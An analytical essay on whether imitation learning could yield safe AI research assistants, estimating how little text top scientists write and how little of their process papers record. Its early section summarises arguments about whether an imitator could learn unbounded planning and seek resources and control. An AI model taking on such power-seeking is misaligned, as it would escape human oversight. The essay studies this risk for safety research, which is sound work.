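# How little text the best researchers leave, and what that means for training AI systems to imitate them

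## Why imitating researchers depends on what they wrote down

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a model on examples of what people did, so that it does what a person would have done in the same situation. The person or group who supplies the examples is the demonstrator, and the trained model is the imitator. Some AI safety researchers would like to use this method to build models that do research, including research on how to keep more powerful AI systems under control. The method appeals to them because an imitator of decent people should behave roughly as decent people do. But an imitator can copy only what somebody recorded, and researchers leave behind mostly text, often written after the most interesting work was done.

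### How an imitator learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. Suppose it has reached "We repeated the measurement at a lower temperature, and the effect" in a physics paper. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% to "disappeared", 35% to "persisted" and almost none to unrelated words. The physicist wrote "disappeared". The training procedure calculates how each of the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) contributed to that 40%, and adjusts each one slightly to raise that probability.

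The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. At 40% the error is 0.92, at 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Training lowers the average error over an enormous quantity of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. By repeating this, it continues the physicist's sentence, then the paragraph, then the paper.

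Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An engineer might run the same training procedure on one physicist's collected papers and letters, which would shift the pretrained model's predictions towards what that physicist would have written. A prompt can have a similar effect without further training. If the prompt begins with the physicist's name, the model predicts the sort of text that follows such a name, which is called conditioning.

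Imitation in this broad sense is more common than it sounds. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that translation systems copy human translators, transcription systems copy human transcribers, and object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires no human examples of good answers, so nothing restricts the model to methods a person would use.

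Today's leading systems combine prediction with reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for straying too far from a purely predictive base model. The safety argument for imitation is about purely predictive models, and whether any of it applies to these combined systems is a separate question.

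### The case that imitators are safe

The computer scientist Michael Cohen described the simplest form of the proposal in a forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). His plan was to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and record what they typed in response. A model would be trained to predict the typing until its predictions were good enough. Many copies of it would then run much faster than human thought. Cohen asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, and said that if they could, the plan seemed "pretty safe" to him.

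Six years later he and Marcus Hutter published a fuller defence in *AI Magazine*, titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). Its main premise is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human on both counts, and an advanced imitator is by assumption a good one. They say the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims otherwise. They also answer six arguments that imitators would be an extinction risk, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its behaviour for its own ends.

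One of the six comes from the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. The original version, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), argued that a flexible model biased toward simple explanations will come to approximate the process behind human decisions, including planning. But the model will not get the process exactly right. People plan over a limited stretch of time and for limited ends, while the model might infer a version of planning without those limits, since that version is simpler. Such a planner would probably seek resources and control as means to whatever it was planning for.

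Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its training data. A model in which people act like people in most contexts, but like perfect optimisers in a few, is more complex than one in which they always act like people. The data also contain no behaviour that would support the dangerous model. People sometimes take enormous care over a task, but nobody has ever seized control of the world to make sure that a paper came out well, and a competent predictor can tell the difference.

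I find this fairly convincing about a fully trained learner, but less so about a half-trained one. A participant in the 2019 thread called an early version of the reply "a very good argument", but suggested that neural networks may learn in jumps. A network could learn the idea of planning first and the human restrictions on it only later, with a dangerous period in between.

What would close that interval is more data on how people actually plan, so the reply works best where examples are plentiful.

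Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give a mathematical version of the safety argument in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far. Before each action, the imitator takes the leading candidates and gives every possible action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one candidate puts 60% on repeating an experiment and 40% on publishing, and another puts 50% on each, the imitator repeats the experiment with probability 50% and publishes with probability 40%. The remaining 10% measures the candidates' disagreement and is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

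Cohen and his co-authors prove an upper bound on the probability, under the imitator, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. They also prove that the imitator's requests for help become rare. In their toy example, the demonstrator picks restaurants for three fussy travel-agency clients, who quit if the recommendations go wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight contain a request from a client, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the real decisions.

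The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates and that the imitator can ask the demonstrator questions. The second assumption matters for research because an imitator that has only a mathematician's collected papers can't ask her what she would have tried next. It has to guess at exactly the points where the theorem requires it to ask.

The informal premise has its own weakness, because it is based on how people behave with ordinary human powers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. Even faithful copies are at least a step toward such systems if they run very fast and in large numbers.

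### Whose research the imitator reproduces

Another of Cohen and Hutter's replies shows what the safety costs. Suppose that a model imitates somebody who is writing a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. The author does not know how to conquer the world, so the story will contain a sketch of a plan and not a plan that works, and the imitation will be no better. Cohen and Hutter offer this as reassurance. But the same reasoning applies to an author who does not know how to prove a theorem or how to align a powerful AI. Christiano listed the problem among his doubts about the method: Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, noted that the human may simply not be very good at the task. (He suspected that imitating a human who already has AI help would get round it.)

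So it matters a great deal which researchers an AI system imitates. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research "at or above the level of top human experts". Such a system, he reasons, would do at least as well as human researchers could have done alone, only much faster. We can't assume the same of a system at the level of the average researcher. It would produce a lot of useful average work, but that may not be enough if the problem needs ideas that only a handful of people could produce.

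Carlsmith considers imitation as one route to this goal, and a fast one if it works. He imagines a top alignment researcher named Bob and a model that has learned from enough of Bob's output to be trusted to act like him, even on questions where nobody can check the answers. He calls it "a very open question" whether this works in principle, without access to Bob's thoughts, or in practice, given how much data from Bob exists, though experiments could help answer it.

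He raises data scarcity separately, as a general obstacle to automating alignment research. He writes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of the kind of work wanted and few experts who can give feedback, and that such data can be crucial both for making a model capable and for getting a capable model to do its best. Later in the essay, he lists data scarcity among what he calls resource problems. He considers these extremely serious and says he has nothing especially fancy to offer in response. If data scarcity turns out to be serious, he writes, people will need to find a way around it. He adds that "this barrier could prove more fundamental" but does not elaborate. In an appendix, he says only that the shortage seems especially pressing in alignment, again because the field is young.

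A young field's shortage of written work eases as the field ages. The worry that the best researchers leave too little text to imitate goes further than Carlsmith takes it, because it would apply even to number theory, which has centuries of publications.

A shortage of text from the best researchers also affects safety and ability differently. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, one reader objected that an imitator accurate enough to be safe would need much more specific and expensive data than a dangerous AI would. Cohen answered that small errors about human values would not be catastrophic, since modelling people as wholly indifferent to human life would be a very extreme mistake. If he is right, almost any large body of human writing helps to prevent that mistake, because nearly everyone who writes cares whether people live. Far less text shows how an exceptional researcher chooses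 a problem, so the shortage would then be more likely to produce a harmless and rather ordinary imitator than a dangerous one.

### The scarcity argument

Even a large body of elite text might be the wrong kind of text. Result text presents a finished finding and the case for it. Here is an invented example:

> Below 40 kelvin the effect disappears in all six samples.
> This rules out the surface explanation.

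Process text records work under way, including drafts, failed attempts and reasons for choices. The same physicist's notebook, equally invented, might have this:

> Either the effect disappears at 38 K or the contact has come loose again. I should swap the sample before believing it. If the disappearance is real, the surface idea is wrong and I can stop polishing.

A model trained on the paper learns to predict the word "disappears". Only the notebook would train it to predict the suspicion about the loose contact, the quick test that would settle it, and the decision about what to drop, all of which an AI research assistant would have to come up with itself.

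With the two kinds of text apart, the argument goes like this:

1. A small number of people do the hardest and most important research.
2. Those people left little text, compared with everything that a model reads in training.
3. Only a part of that text shows the work being done, and the rest presents results.
4. An imitator that learns from the written record will therefore reproduce ordinary research, and not the research of the best.

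The first three steps only require counting, once someone has decided what to count. "Best" could mean prize winners, the most-cited 1% or a list of names, and the totals will depend on which definition is used. In alignment, even the list of names is disputed. Carlsmith observes that researchers disagree about which existing work is good, and asks who gets to say what the top level is. Separating text about process from text about results also takes some judgement, since a paper may spend a page on an approach that failed.

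Counting text can't establish this conclusion, because it is a claim about learning, but there is a simple reason to believe it. Training reduces the average error over all tokens. If elite text makes up one token in 100,000 (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), reducing the error on elite text by 0.5 lowers the average by 0.000005. A similar improvement on ordinary text lowers it nearly 100,000 times as much, and a model of limited size will tend to learn whatever lowers the average most. A participant in the 2019 thread asked how a predictor is to concentrate on a person's strategic reasoning and not on quirks and irrelevant errors. Nothing in the training objective makes it do so, because a token that reflects a punctuation habit counts as much as one that reflects the choice of a hypothesis.

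A language model, however, predicts what comes next given what came before, rather than averaging over all the authors in its training data. Given the opening of a great mathematician's paper, a perfect predictor would continue it as that mathematician would, however rare such papers were in its training. Real models fall short of this, and the fourth step depends on how far they fall short for rare authors and on whether they can work back from a finished result to the unwritten thinking behind it. If they can reconstruct that thinking well, a shortage of notebooks matters much less than the first three steps suggest.

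## How much text the best researchers publish

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the elite share, which is the text that elite researchers wrote divided by all the text in some larger body. But the published counts of researchers and papers are good enough to build one:

elite text = researchers × papers each × tokens per paper × share of the wording that is theirs

Good counts of researchers and papers exist for several elite groups, and a rough guess at the length of a paper is enough. Each researcher's share of the writing is harder to estimate, because most papers have several authors and don't show who wrote which sentence. The easiest approach is to credit each author with the whole of every paper at first, then reduce the totals.

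### Paper lengths and training sets

The estimates below assume that an article is 10,000 tokens long, or about 7,500 words. Short physics letters are a fraction of that length, and long mathematics papers are several times as long. If the true average is 5,000 or 15,000 tokens, every total halves or grows by half. Those errors are small compared with the differences between the elite groups below, whose totals differ by factors of more than a hundred.

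The best researchers' share of scientific text also depends on the total amount. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2019) uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that held records of 174,910,379 papers in June 2018. At 10,000 tokens each, the full papers would come to about 1.7 trillion tokens. The records don't include the full text, though, and much of it is behind paywalls. The Pile, an open collection of training text from 2020, has roughly 50 gigabytes of papers from the preprint server arXiv and 100 gigabytes from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. That is 30 to 50 billion tokens, depending on the average number of characters per token, or 2 to 3% of the 1.7 trillion.

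A whole training set is the more relevant body of text for an imitator. Meta reported more than 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Many developers don't disclose a figure. The shares below are fractions of 15 trillion tokens, and dividing them by 2.4 gives the shares for Alibaba's figure.

### One prolific scientist

Li and colleagues found that Nobel laureates in chemistry published an average of 262 papers over a career, compared with 155 in physiology or medicine and 111 in physics. If a laureate gets full credit for every paper, 262 papers come to 2.6 million tokens, or about two million words. That would fill twenty books of a hundred thousand words each, but it is less than 2 parts in 10 million of a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

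Some people publish much faster than that. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) counted publications between 1996 and 2011 in Scopus, a large database made up mostly of journal articles. Among people who had published something every year, the most prolific 1% had at least 528 items each, or one every eleven days. At full credit, 528 items come to 5.3 million tokens, still under 4 parts in 10 million. Full credit is hard to believe, though, since hardly anyone can write a whole paper every eleven days for 16 years.

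### All the science laureates

Going from one researcher to several hundred helps less than one might hope. Li and colleagues tried to find the papers of all 590 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine between 1900 and 2016, and succeeded for 545. The difficulty was matching people to names. The biologist David Baltimore, for instance, had 24 author profiles in the database.

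The team first listed papers that definitely belonged to each laureate, using Nobel lectures, home pages and Wikipedia. They then searched papers by authors with a matching name, added any that cited a paper already on the list, and repeated the search with the longer list until they found no new papers. This works rather well because scientists often cite themselves. Finally, they merged every profile that had at least one paper on the list.

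The final count was 93,394 papers, or 934 million tokens at full credit. The papers are 0.05% of those in the Microsoft Academic Graph, and the tokens are about 62 parts in a million of the training set.

The list wrongly includes some papers and misses others. Li and colleagues compared it with the CVs of 30 laureates and found that 82.3% of the papers listed for them were in the CVs, and 92.2% of the papers in the CVs were on the list. If those rates hold for all the laureates, the true total is nearer 83,000. A similar comparison with 29 Google Scholar profiles suggests 97,000. *SciSciNet*, a large open collection of data about science, gives 87,316 after merging duplicate records of the same paper. None of these corrections changes the share by much more than a tenth.

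The choice of people matters more. These prizes have no category for mathematics or computer science, and many equally good scientists never win one. If there are nine such people for every laureate and they publish at the same rate, the enlarged group would account for about half a percent of scholarly papers and 0.06% of the training set, again at full credit.

Most of what laureates publish is not the work they won the prize for. Li and colleagues identified 874 prize-winning papers, under 1% of the total. These come to 8.7 million tokens, or a little over half a part per million. If an imitator needs the best research rather than everything by the best researchers, it has about as much text to learn from as the collected papers of three chemistry laureates. Keeping only papers from laureates' early years would not be a good way to raise the share of important work among their other papers,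 because, apart from the prize-winning paper, their important works fell at more or less random points in their careers, as they do for ordinary scientists.

### The 1% who publish every year

Under a wider definition, the elite contribute to a much larger share of publications. Ioannidis and colleagues call people who published at least one item in each of the 16 calendar years they studied the "continuously publishing core". This core included 150,608 of 15,153,100 authors, just under 1%, but 41.7% of the 25.8 million items from those years had at least one core member as an author. So did 2,778 (87.1%) of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

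At full credit, the core's 10.75 million papers amount to 108 billion tokens, which is 0.7% of the training set and more than a hundred times the laureates' total.

The papers by members of the core also have other authors, so the core wrote less than 41.7% of the literature. Members of the core averaged 122.7 items each in the study, and everyone else averaged 4.9. Multiplying by the number of people in each group gives 18.5 million author slots (one slot is one name on one paper) for the core and 73.5 million for everyone else, so the core fills about 20% of the slots. If co-authors always wrote equal parts, and the core worked in teams of ordinary size, it would have written about 20% of the text. The real figure is probably lower, because a paper with many authors is more likely to include a member of the core, and each author of such a paper writes less of it.

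Even so, 20% of the literature is a lot to come from 1% of its authors. Laureates also publish far more individually than most authors do, and their share of the literature is tiny because there are so few of them. A laureate publishes 171 papers on average over a career, while an author outside the core publishes an average of about five over the 16 years, with a median of one.

Kent Anderson attacked the study in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, and ended up "99% convinced" that it could not support its claims. His main complaint is that the study relies on Scopus author identifiers, and Scopus often splits one person into several. He reports that more than 700 records in a sample of more than 1,000 had this fault. He also cites World Bank data that put the number of people in research and development at 8.9 million, well short of the study's 15 million. He thinks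 the researchers' check of a random sample of only 20 identifiers was feeble. All 20 core identifiers in their check did belong to a single person each, but finding no errors in a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of about one in seven.

Some of these problems matter less than they seem to. A count of fifteen million authors over 16 years is consistent with nine million researchers at any one time, because people enter and leave research. Even if 8.9 million were the right total, the core would be 1.7% of authors instead of 1%. Splitting a person's record makes it harder for them to qualify for the core. Merging two people into one record is a more worrying mistake, but the check of 20 names found no case of it.

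Anderson also objects to using calendar years, since two papers 23 months apart can fall in consecutive years or skip a year, depending on the month. Ioannidis and colleagues had also tried two-year windows, which tripled the core to 465,181 people, about 3% of authors, but left it very different from everybody else. Anderson is mistaken on two details. He assumes that the data include books and patents, which this version of Scopus left out, and he estimates 71 items per core author by treating every paper as though it had only one core author.

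His objections about what counts as an item and as an author are stronger. Scopus includes editorials and letters along with research papers, so 10,000 tokens per item is too high an estimate for part of the core's output. He also wonders whether the study just found senior researchers, who collect more honorary authorships. That objection hardly affects a count of people, but it could greatly reduce a count of the words they wrote.

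Another bias favours the core, because core authors more often work in fields that open text collections cover well. Medical research accounted for 33% of a sample of core authors but only 21% of other authors, and mathematics and physics for 15.7% against 5.7%. The core practically did not exist in the humanities. Among open collections, arXiv is strongest in physics, mathematics and computing, and PubMed Central is biomedical. A model trained only on open papers may therefore get rather more of the core's work than the core's share of the whole literature would suggest.

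### Why the top 1% write so much

The core is defined by persistence. Publishing every year doesn't make anyone brilliant, but it does go along with influence. Ioannidis and colleagues report that 73.3% of the core had an h-index of 16 or more, meaning at least 16 papers with at least 16 citations each, compared with under 1% of other authors. But there are so many other authors that this small percentage amounts to 144,435 people, more than the 110,402 core authors who reached the same threshold. If the elite were defined as everyone with an h-index of 16 or more, it would include 1.7% of authors, and more than half of them would come from outside the core.

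Larivière and Costas (2016), in *How Many Is Too Many?*, tested whether researchers who publish more are also more influential. For 28,078,476 researchers who first published between 1980 and 2013, they measured what proportion of each person's papers were among the top 1% most cited in their field and year, excluding self-citations. The average is 1% by definition. Among medical and life scientists who first published between 1981 and 1985, those with fewer than ten papers generally fell below 1%, while those with more than 200 reached between 2 and 3%.

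So someone with 200 papers at a rate of 2.5% has five papers in the top group, while a hundred people with eight papers each, at a rate of just under 1%, have fewer than eight in total. Going by the older cohort's figures, a researcher who has written several of the most cited papers has almost certainly written many others. Any group of top researchers chosen by citations will therefore tend to have published a lot of text.

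The pattern is weaker among younger researchers. For medical and life scientists who began between 2009 and 2013, the proportion of highly cited papers rose with the number of papers at first, but was lower for those with more than 30. The pattern also fails in law, the arts and the humanities, where Larivière and Costas found the highest proportion of top papers among researchers who published less than one paper a year. In these fields, the people one would most like to imitate may be those who publish little, at least in journals.

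Between the core and the laureates, the share falls roughly in line with the number of people. In the Ioannidis and colleagues data, only 3,269 authors published at least ten papers every year. They make up 0.02% of the authors but, with at least 160 papers each, fill at least 0.57% of the author slots. They are over-represented by a factor of at least 26, compared with about 20 for the core as a whole. Smaller, more productive groups publish more text per person, but not nearly enough to make up for having fewer people.

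### Who writes a co-authored paper

All the totals that give each author full credit for a paper are too high, especially for recent science. A laureate from 1920 probably wrote most of the words published under his name, but the head of a modern laboratory may have written few of them. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) reports that single authors wrote over 80% of papers in the 1960s, but by the 2010s they wrote 50% in sociology, 26% in economics and 7% in computer science.

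Some journals ask each author to state what they did. In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues analysed these statements for 87,002 papers from the Public Library of Science (PLOS), a publisher of mainly biomedical journals. The average paper had 7.3 authors, and 3.3 of them said they helped write it. In mathematics, physics and the social sciences, around 80% of authors said they helped write the paper, compared with 45.5% of authorships overall.

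More than half of all authorships involve no writing, but senior scientists usually do write. Authors who claimed to have written a paper had first published 12.6 years earlier on average, compared with 6.8 years for those who performed the experiments. If these claims are accurate, excluding authorships that involved no writing should mostly lower the paper counts of junior co-authors in the laboratory.

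I would not rely heavily on claims to have "written the paper", since the phrase can mean anything from writing a full draft to adding a few comments in the margin. Larivière and colleagues note that writing brings so much credit that scientists find it very difficult to give up the claim, however advanced their careers. A newer classification called CRediT separates writing the original draft from reviewing and editing. *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) reports that a smaller proportion of authors claimed the original draft under CRediT than had claimed to have written the paper under the old scheme.

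Yang and colleagues estimate how much of a paper each author wrote without asking anyone. They use the paper's source code in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics and physics, in which authors can define their own shorthand commands, or macros. People tend to carry their macros from one paper to the next, so a macro can help identify who wrote the text. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, the researchers found 40 macros that matched Lindner's earlier papers and 8 that matched Huber's, so they assigned five sixths of the writing to Lindner and one sixth to Huber.

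Across the 411,808 papers in which the researchers could trace at least one author's macros to a major section, first authors wrote the most, and contributions declined along the author list, with a slight recovery for last authors in large teams. This is an important pattern for the elite because the last author is often the senior one. Last authors also concentrated on different sections. Compared with first authors, they left more of their macros in introductions and discussions and fewer in methods and results. (This is a statement about how each author divides up their own writing. A last author could still have written less of the introduction than the first author did.)

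Yang and colleagues tested the method against journal contribution statements. Of the people it identified as writers, 88% were also listed as writers there, and it found 69% of all the writers listed. They also obtained the complete editing history of two papers from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, and compared the ranking of authors by edits with the method's ranking. The correlation was 0.50 over 14 cases, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.07). Macros appear mainly where there is notation, so they are weak evidence of who wrote the ordinary prose. An author with a long history of macros also leaves more traces than a student with none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which probably means that the senior authors wrote even less than the method suggests.

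Both kinds of evidence rule out giving a researcher credit for all the wording of their papers, but they give different estimates of the right share. For a single laureate, dividing each paper equally among 7.3 authors would give 14% of the wording, and dividing it equally among 3.3 writers would give 30%. Older papers with one or two authors raise the share, so 15 to 50% seems a reasonable range. The range for the core is different because its papers have 1.7 core authors on average. Equal division gives those authors nearly half of the wording together, and a lower figure of a quarter would allow for senior authors who draft less than an equal share.

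| Elite | Papers | Share of all papers | Wording of their own, in tokens | Tokens per million in a 15-trillion-token training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average chemistry laureate | 262 | 0.00015% | 0.4 to 1.3 million | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| 545 science laureates | 93,394 | 0.05% | 140 to 470 million | 9 to 31 |
| 150,608 continuous publishers | 10.75 million | 41.7% | 27 to 54 billion | 1,800 to 3,600 |

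The share of papers is measured against the Microsoft Academic Graph for the laureates and against Scopus from 1996 to 2011 for the continuous publishers. The last column makes the generous assumption that the training set contains the full text of every paper. If it contains only as much scholarly text as The Pile, and each group's share of that text stays the same, the continuous publishers drop to between 200 and 700 tokens per million and the laureates to less than one. The laureates' figure would probably be even lower, because many of them died long before arXiv existed.

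The scarcity argument depends on elite text being rare. Text by the laureates is rare on every version of this estimate, but for the top 1% it depends on the comparison. Their text makes up a fraction of a percent of a training set, as do most kinds of specialist writing. Within scholarly text, they wrote something like 10 to 20% of the words, so a model that learns from papers how scientists write learns a good part of it from them. A lack of published papers is therefore unlikely to stop a safe AI researcher from matching the top percentile. But if it has to match the few dozen people who reshape a field, the shortage is severe, and better access to journals can't do much about it.

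Books would raise the totals somewhat. A scientist who writes a 100,000-word book alone adds about 133,000 tokens. Three such books would add 400,000 tokens to the chemist's 0.4 to 1.3 million, which is a substantial increase for one person but negligible for the training set. Notebooks and letters could add more, but they are a different kind of text, and few scientists have left large published collections of them.

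### Elite ideas in other people's words

Far more text restates the best researchers' ideas than they wrote themselves. If every paper that cites one of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations spends a single 40-token sentence on its result, those sentences add up to more than 40,000 tokens about a paper of 10,000 tokens. Textbooks, lecture notes, encyclopedia articles and exam questions add to that for decades, and for the most famous results the restatements together must be many thousands of times longer than the original. A model could therefore know the theory of relativity very well without having read anything Einstein wrote.

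This mostly solves the problem for a model that only needs to know what the best researchers found. The laureates' tiny share in the table would then understate their influence on what the model learns, because physics students who write out derivations are spreading laureates' ideas.

Derivations of a laureate's result by students and textbook writers are much less useful for imitating the laureate than for learning the result. The students choose their own wording, examples and order of steps. A good textbook writer also tends to replace the original argument with a shorter one that somebody found later. This makes the idea easier to learn, but it removes the clumsy notation and detours that might have shown how the discoverer first got there. A million such derivations would train a model to explain the result as a competent teacher does, but would contain almost nothing about why the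 discoverer thought to look for it.

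## How much of the work behind a paper gets written down

The discoverer's own papers often leave that reason out too. Scientists usually write a paper once they have something to report, and by then the wrong turns are weeks or years behind them. Estimates of how much survives tend to mix up two fractions:

process share = words of process text in published papers ÷ all the words in those papers

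reported share = research work that some published text describes ÷ all the research work that people did

Suppose a chemist spends 100 days on a project and publishes a paper of 7,500 words. The paper describes the experiments from ten of those days and uses 300 words to explain why she gave up an earlier method. The process share is therefore 4% of the words, and the reported share is about 10% of the days. A small table of the experiments that failed on 50 other days would add perhaps a hundred words and raise the reported share to 60%. Three more pages about a single decision would raise the process share but barely change the reported share.

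Papers give an imitator few words about how researchers make decisions when the process share is low, and they leave out most of the situations that require those decisions when the reported share is low.

Measuring the process share would be tedious but simple. Readers would label each sentence in a sample of papers as process or result, then count the words. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. The reported share is harder to measure because somebody would have to log everything a research team does and then look for each entry in the team's publications. The answer would also depend on whether the work was counted in hours, experiments or ideas. All the evidence below is therefore indirect.

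### Medawar's complaint about the form of papers

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the Nobel Prize-winning immunologist Peter Medawar argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work. The piece was a BBC talk, which Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date to 1963. Medawar objected to the order of events in papers, not to their facts or to how scientists interpret them. In a typical biology paper, the results section presents a stream of facts as though the scientist had expected nothing in particular, and the scientist considers what they might mean only in the discussion section.

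Medawar blamed this on the theory that discovery starts with unprejudiced observation, from which general truths somehow emerge. In his view, research starts with a guess. The guess determines which experiments a scientist does and which observations seem relevant, so those choices make little sense to a reader who doesn't know what the guess was. He wanted scientists to put the discussion first in their papers and to admit that they had guessed.

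If he was right, an imitator can learn from papers a sequence of thoughts that nobody had. A sentence like "We next asked whether the surface was responsible" looks like process text, but the physicist may have asked that question a year earlier, or only after a reviewer raised it. A strict count of process text would include only passages that record what happened, while a looser one would also include any reasons the researchers give for their choices, even if they thought of them afterwards.

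Medawar offered no measurements and admitted he was exaggerating somewhat. His description also fits experimental biology better than mathematics, since mathematicians don't present their work as starting from observations.

### What papers omit about work that succeeded

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured whether machine-learning papers contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. They used PaperBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. For 23 papers from a 2024 conference, experts had listed a total of 8,921 requirements for a successful reproduction. A language model compared each requirement with the text of the paper, cited the relevant passage, and judged whether the paper specified the requirement fully, partly or not at all.

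| Type of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the code | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training a model. Missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the gaps, and vague descriptions made up another 21.9%. Papers were especially poor at explaining how to obtain the data, fully specifying only 5.4% of those requirements.

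The papers contain at least some information about more than 95% of the requirements, so the 45.4% figure doesn't mean that they omit half the work. The comparison didn't include any code the researchers had released, which would fill some of the gaps. The judge was a language model, and only 64% of its labels were high-confidence. The result doesn't seem to depend on a few bad papers, though, since the median paper fully specified 45.3% of its requirements.

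A paper could score perfectly on this test and still have a process share of zero. If it gives a learning rate of 0.0003, a reader can repeat the experiment without learning that the researchers tried three other rates first, or why they stopped at that one. But the test shows that papers are incomplete even about the work that succeeded, so counting the final experiments as fully reported would overstate the reported share.

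### What AI agents spend on failure

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate how much work goes into the failures that papers leave out. They analysed 24,008 attempts by 21 AI models at 228 tasks, from a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They counted an attempt as a failure if it fell short of a reference score for the task. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens used.

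The 31.6% of runs that failed averaged 2.58 million tokens, compared with 300,000 for successful ones. These figures imply that failed runs used about 80% of the tokens, so the 59.2% is best treated as a rough figure. Agents reached the reference score in 85.4% of runs on easy tasks and 15.1% on hard ones. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, they fell short 73.4% of the time.

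This doesn't show that human scientists spend 60 or 90% of their effort on failures. An agent typically starts a run knowing nothing about earlier runs, so many agents can waste time on the same bad idea, while a scientist remembers which of their experiments failed. Agents in failed runs used about a quarter of their tokens on solutions that other agents had already found. Scientists can also drop a problem that is going badly or turn a failure into a different paper, but an agent with a fixed task can't do either. Many of the 228 tasks also weren't research.

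The label also applies to a whole run, so the percentages don't measure how much effort went into dead ends. A failed run may consist mostly of sound work, and a successful one may contain dozens of failed attempts. Liu and colleagues say that the failed runs were not wasted, because they ruled things out. Effort is wasted when another agent later repeats the failure with no record of it.

The link with difficulty is the part most likely to hold for people too. If harder problems take more failed attempts, and papers leave out most of those attempts, then papers will report the smallest share of the work for the research an imitator most needs to learn.

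There is some evidence that records of failure are useful as training data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 chemistry experiment in which researchers trained a model on unpublished laboratory records of failed syntheses. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. It had to predict chemical reactions, which is a different task from imitating a chemist, but the failures still contained information that the published successes lacked.

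### Studies that nobody publishes

If a study never leads to a paper, none of its work counts as reported. Such studies are hard to count, because people usually find out about a study by reading the paper. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits avoided this problem in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014) by using the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Researchers submit proposals, other academics review them, and TESS runs the best ones on a representative sample of American adults. The archive lists every experiment, whether or not it led to a paper.

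Franco and colleagues looked for papers on each of 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers when they found none. They classified 221 of the experiments. Of those 221, researchers had written up 80% and published 48% in academic journals.

Whether an experiment was published depended heavily on its result. Around 60% of experiments that supported most of the researchers' hypotheses were published, as were about half of those with mixed results, but only 20% of those with null results, which supported few or no hypotheses. The gap arose mainly before journals were involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Null results made up 22% of the sample but about 32 of the roughly 44 studies that nobody wrote up.

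Twenty-six researchers explained in detail by email why they had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even though some found theirs interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A model trained on those two papers would learn that the hypotheses were right and had been confirmed at the first attempt.

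TESS probably overstates how much of its research social science publishes. The experiments had passed a competitive review and were large enough to give a clear answer, and researchers who have worked to win a grant have more reason than most to publish. The archive also leaves out work that ended with a rejected proposal, which may contain months of thought. The programme has accepted only 22.9% of proposals since 2010. *Knowledge Production Processes*, by Moniz, Druckman and Freese, therefore follows TESS applicants from the beginning, including whether those who fail to get funding continue without it. The same team's *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) extended the comparison of published and unpublished results to projects that began after those in the 2014 study. The 48% figure comes from the earlier projects, and habits may have changed since.

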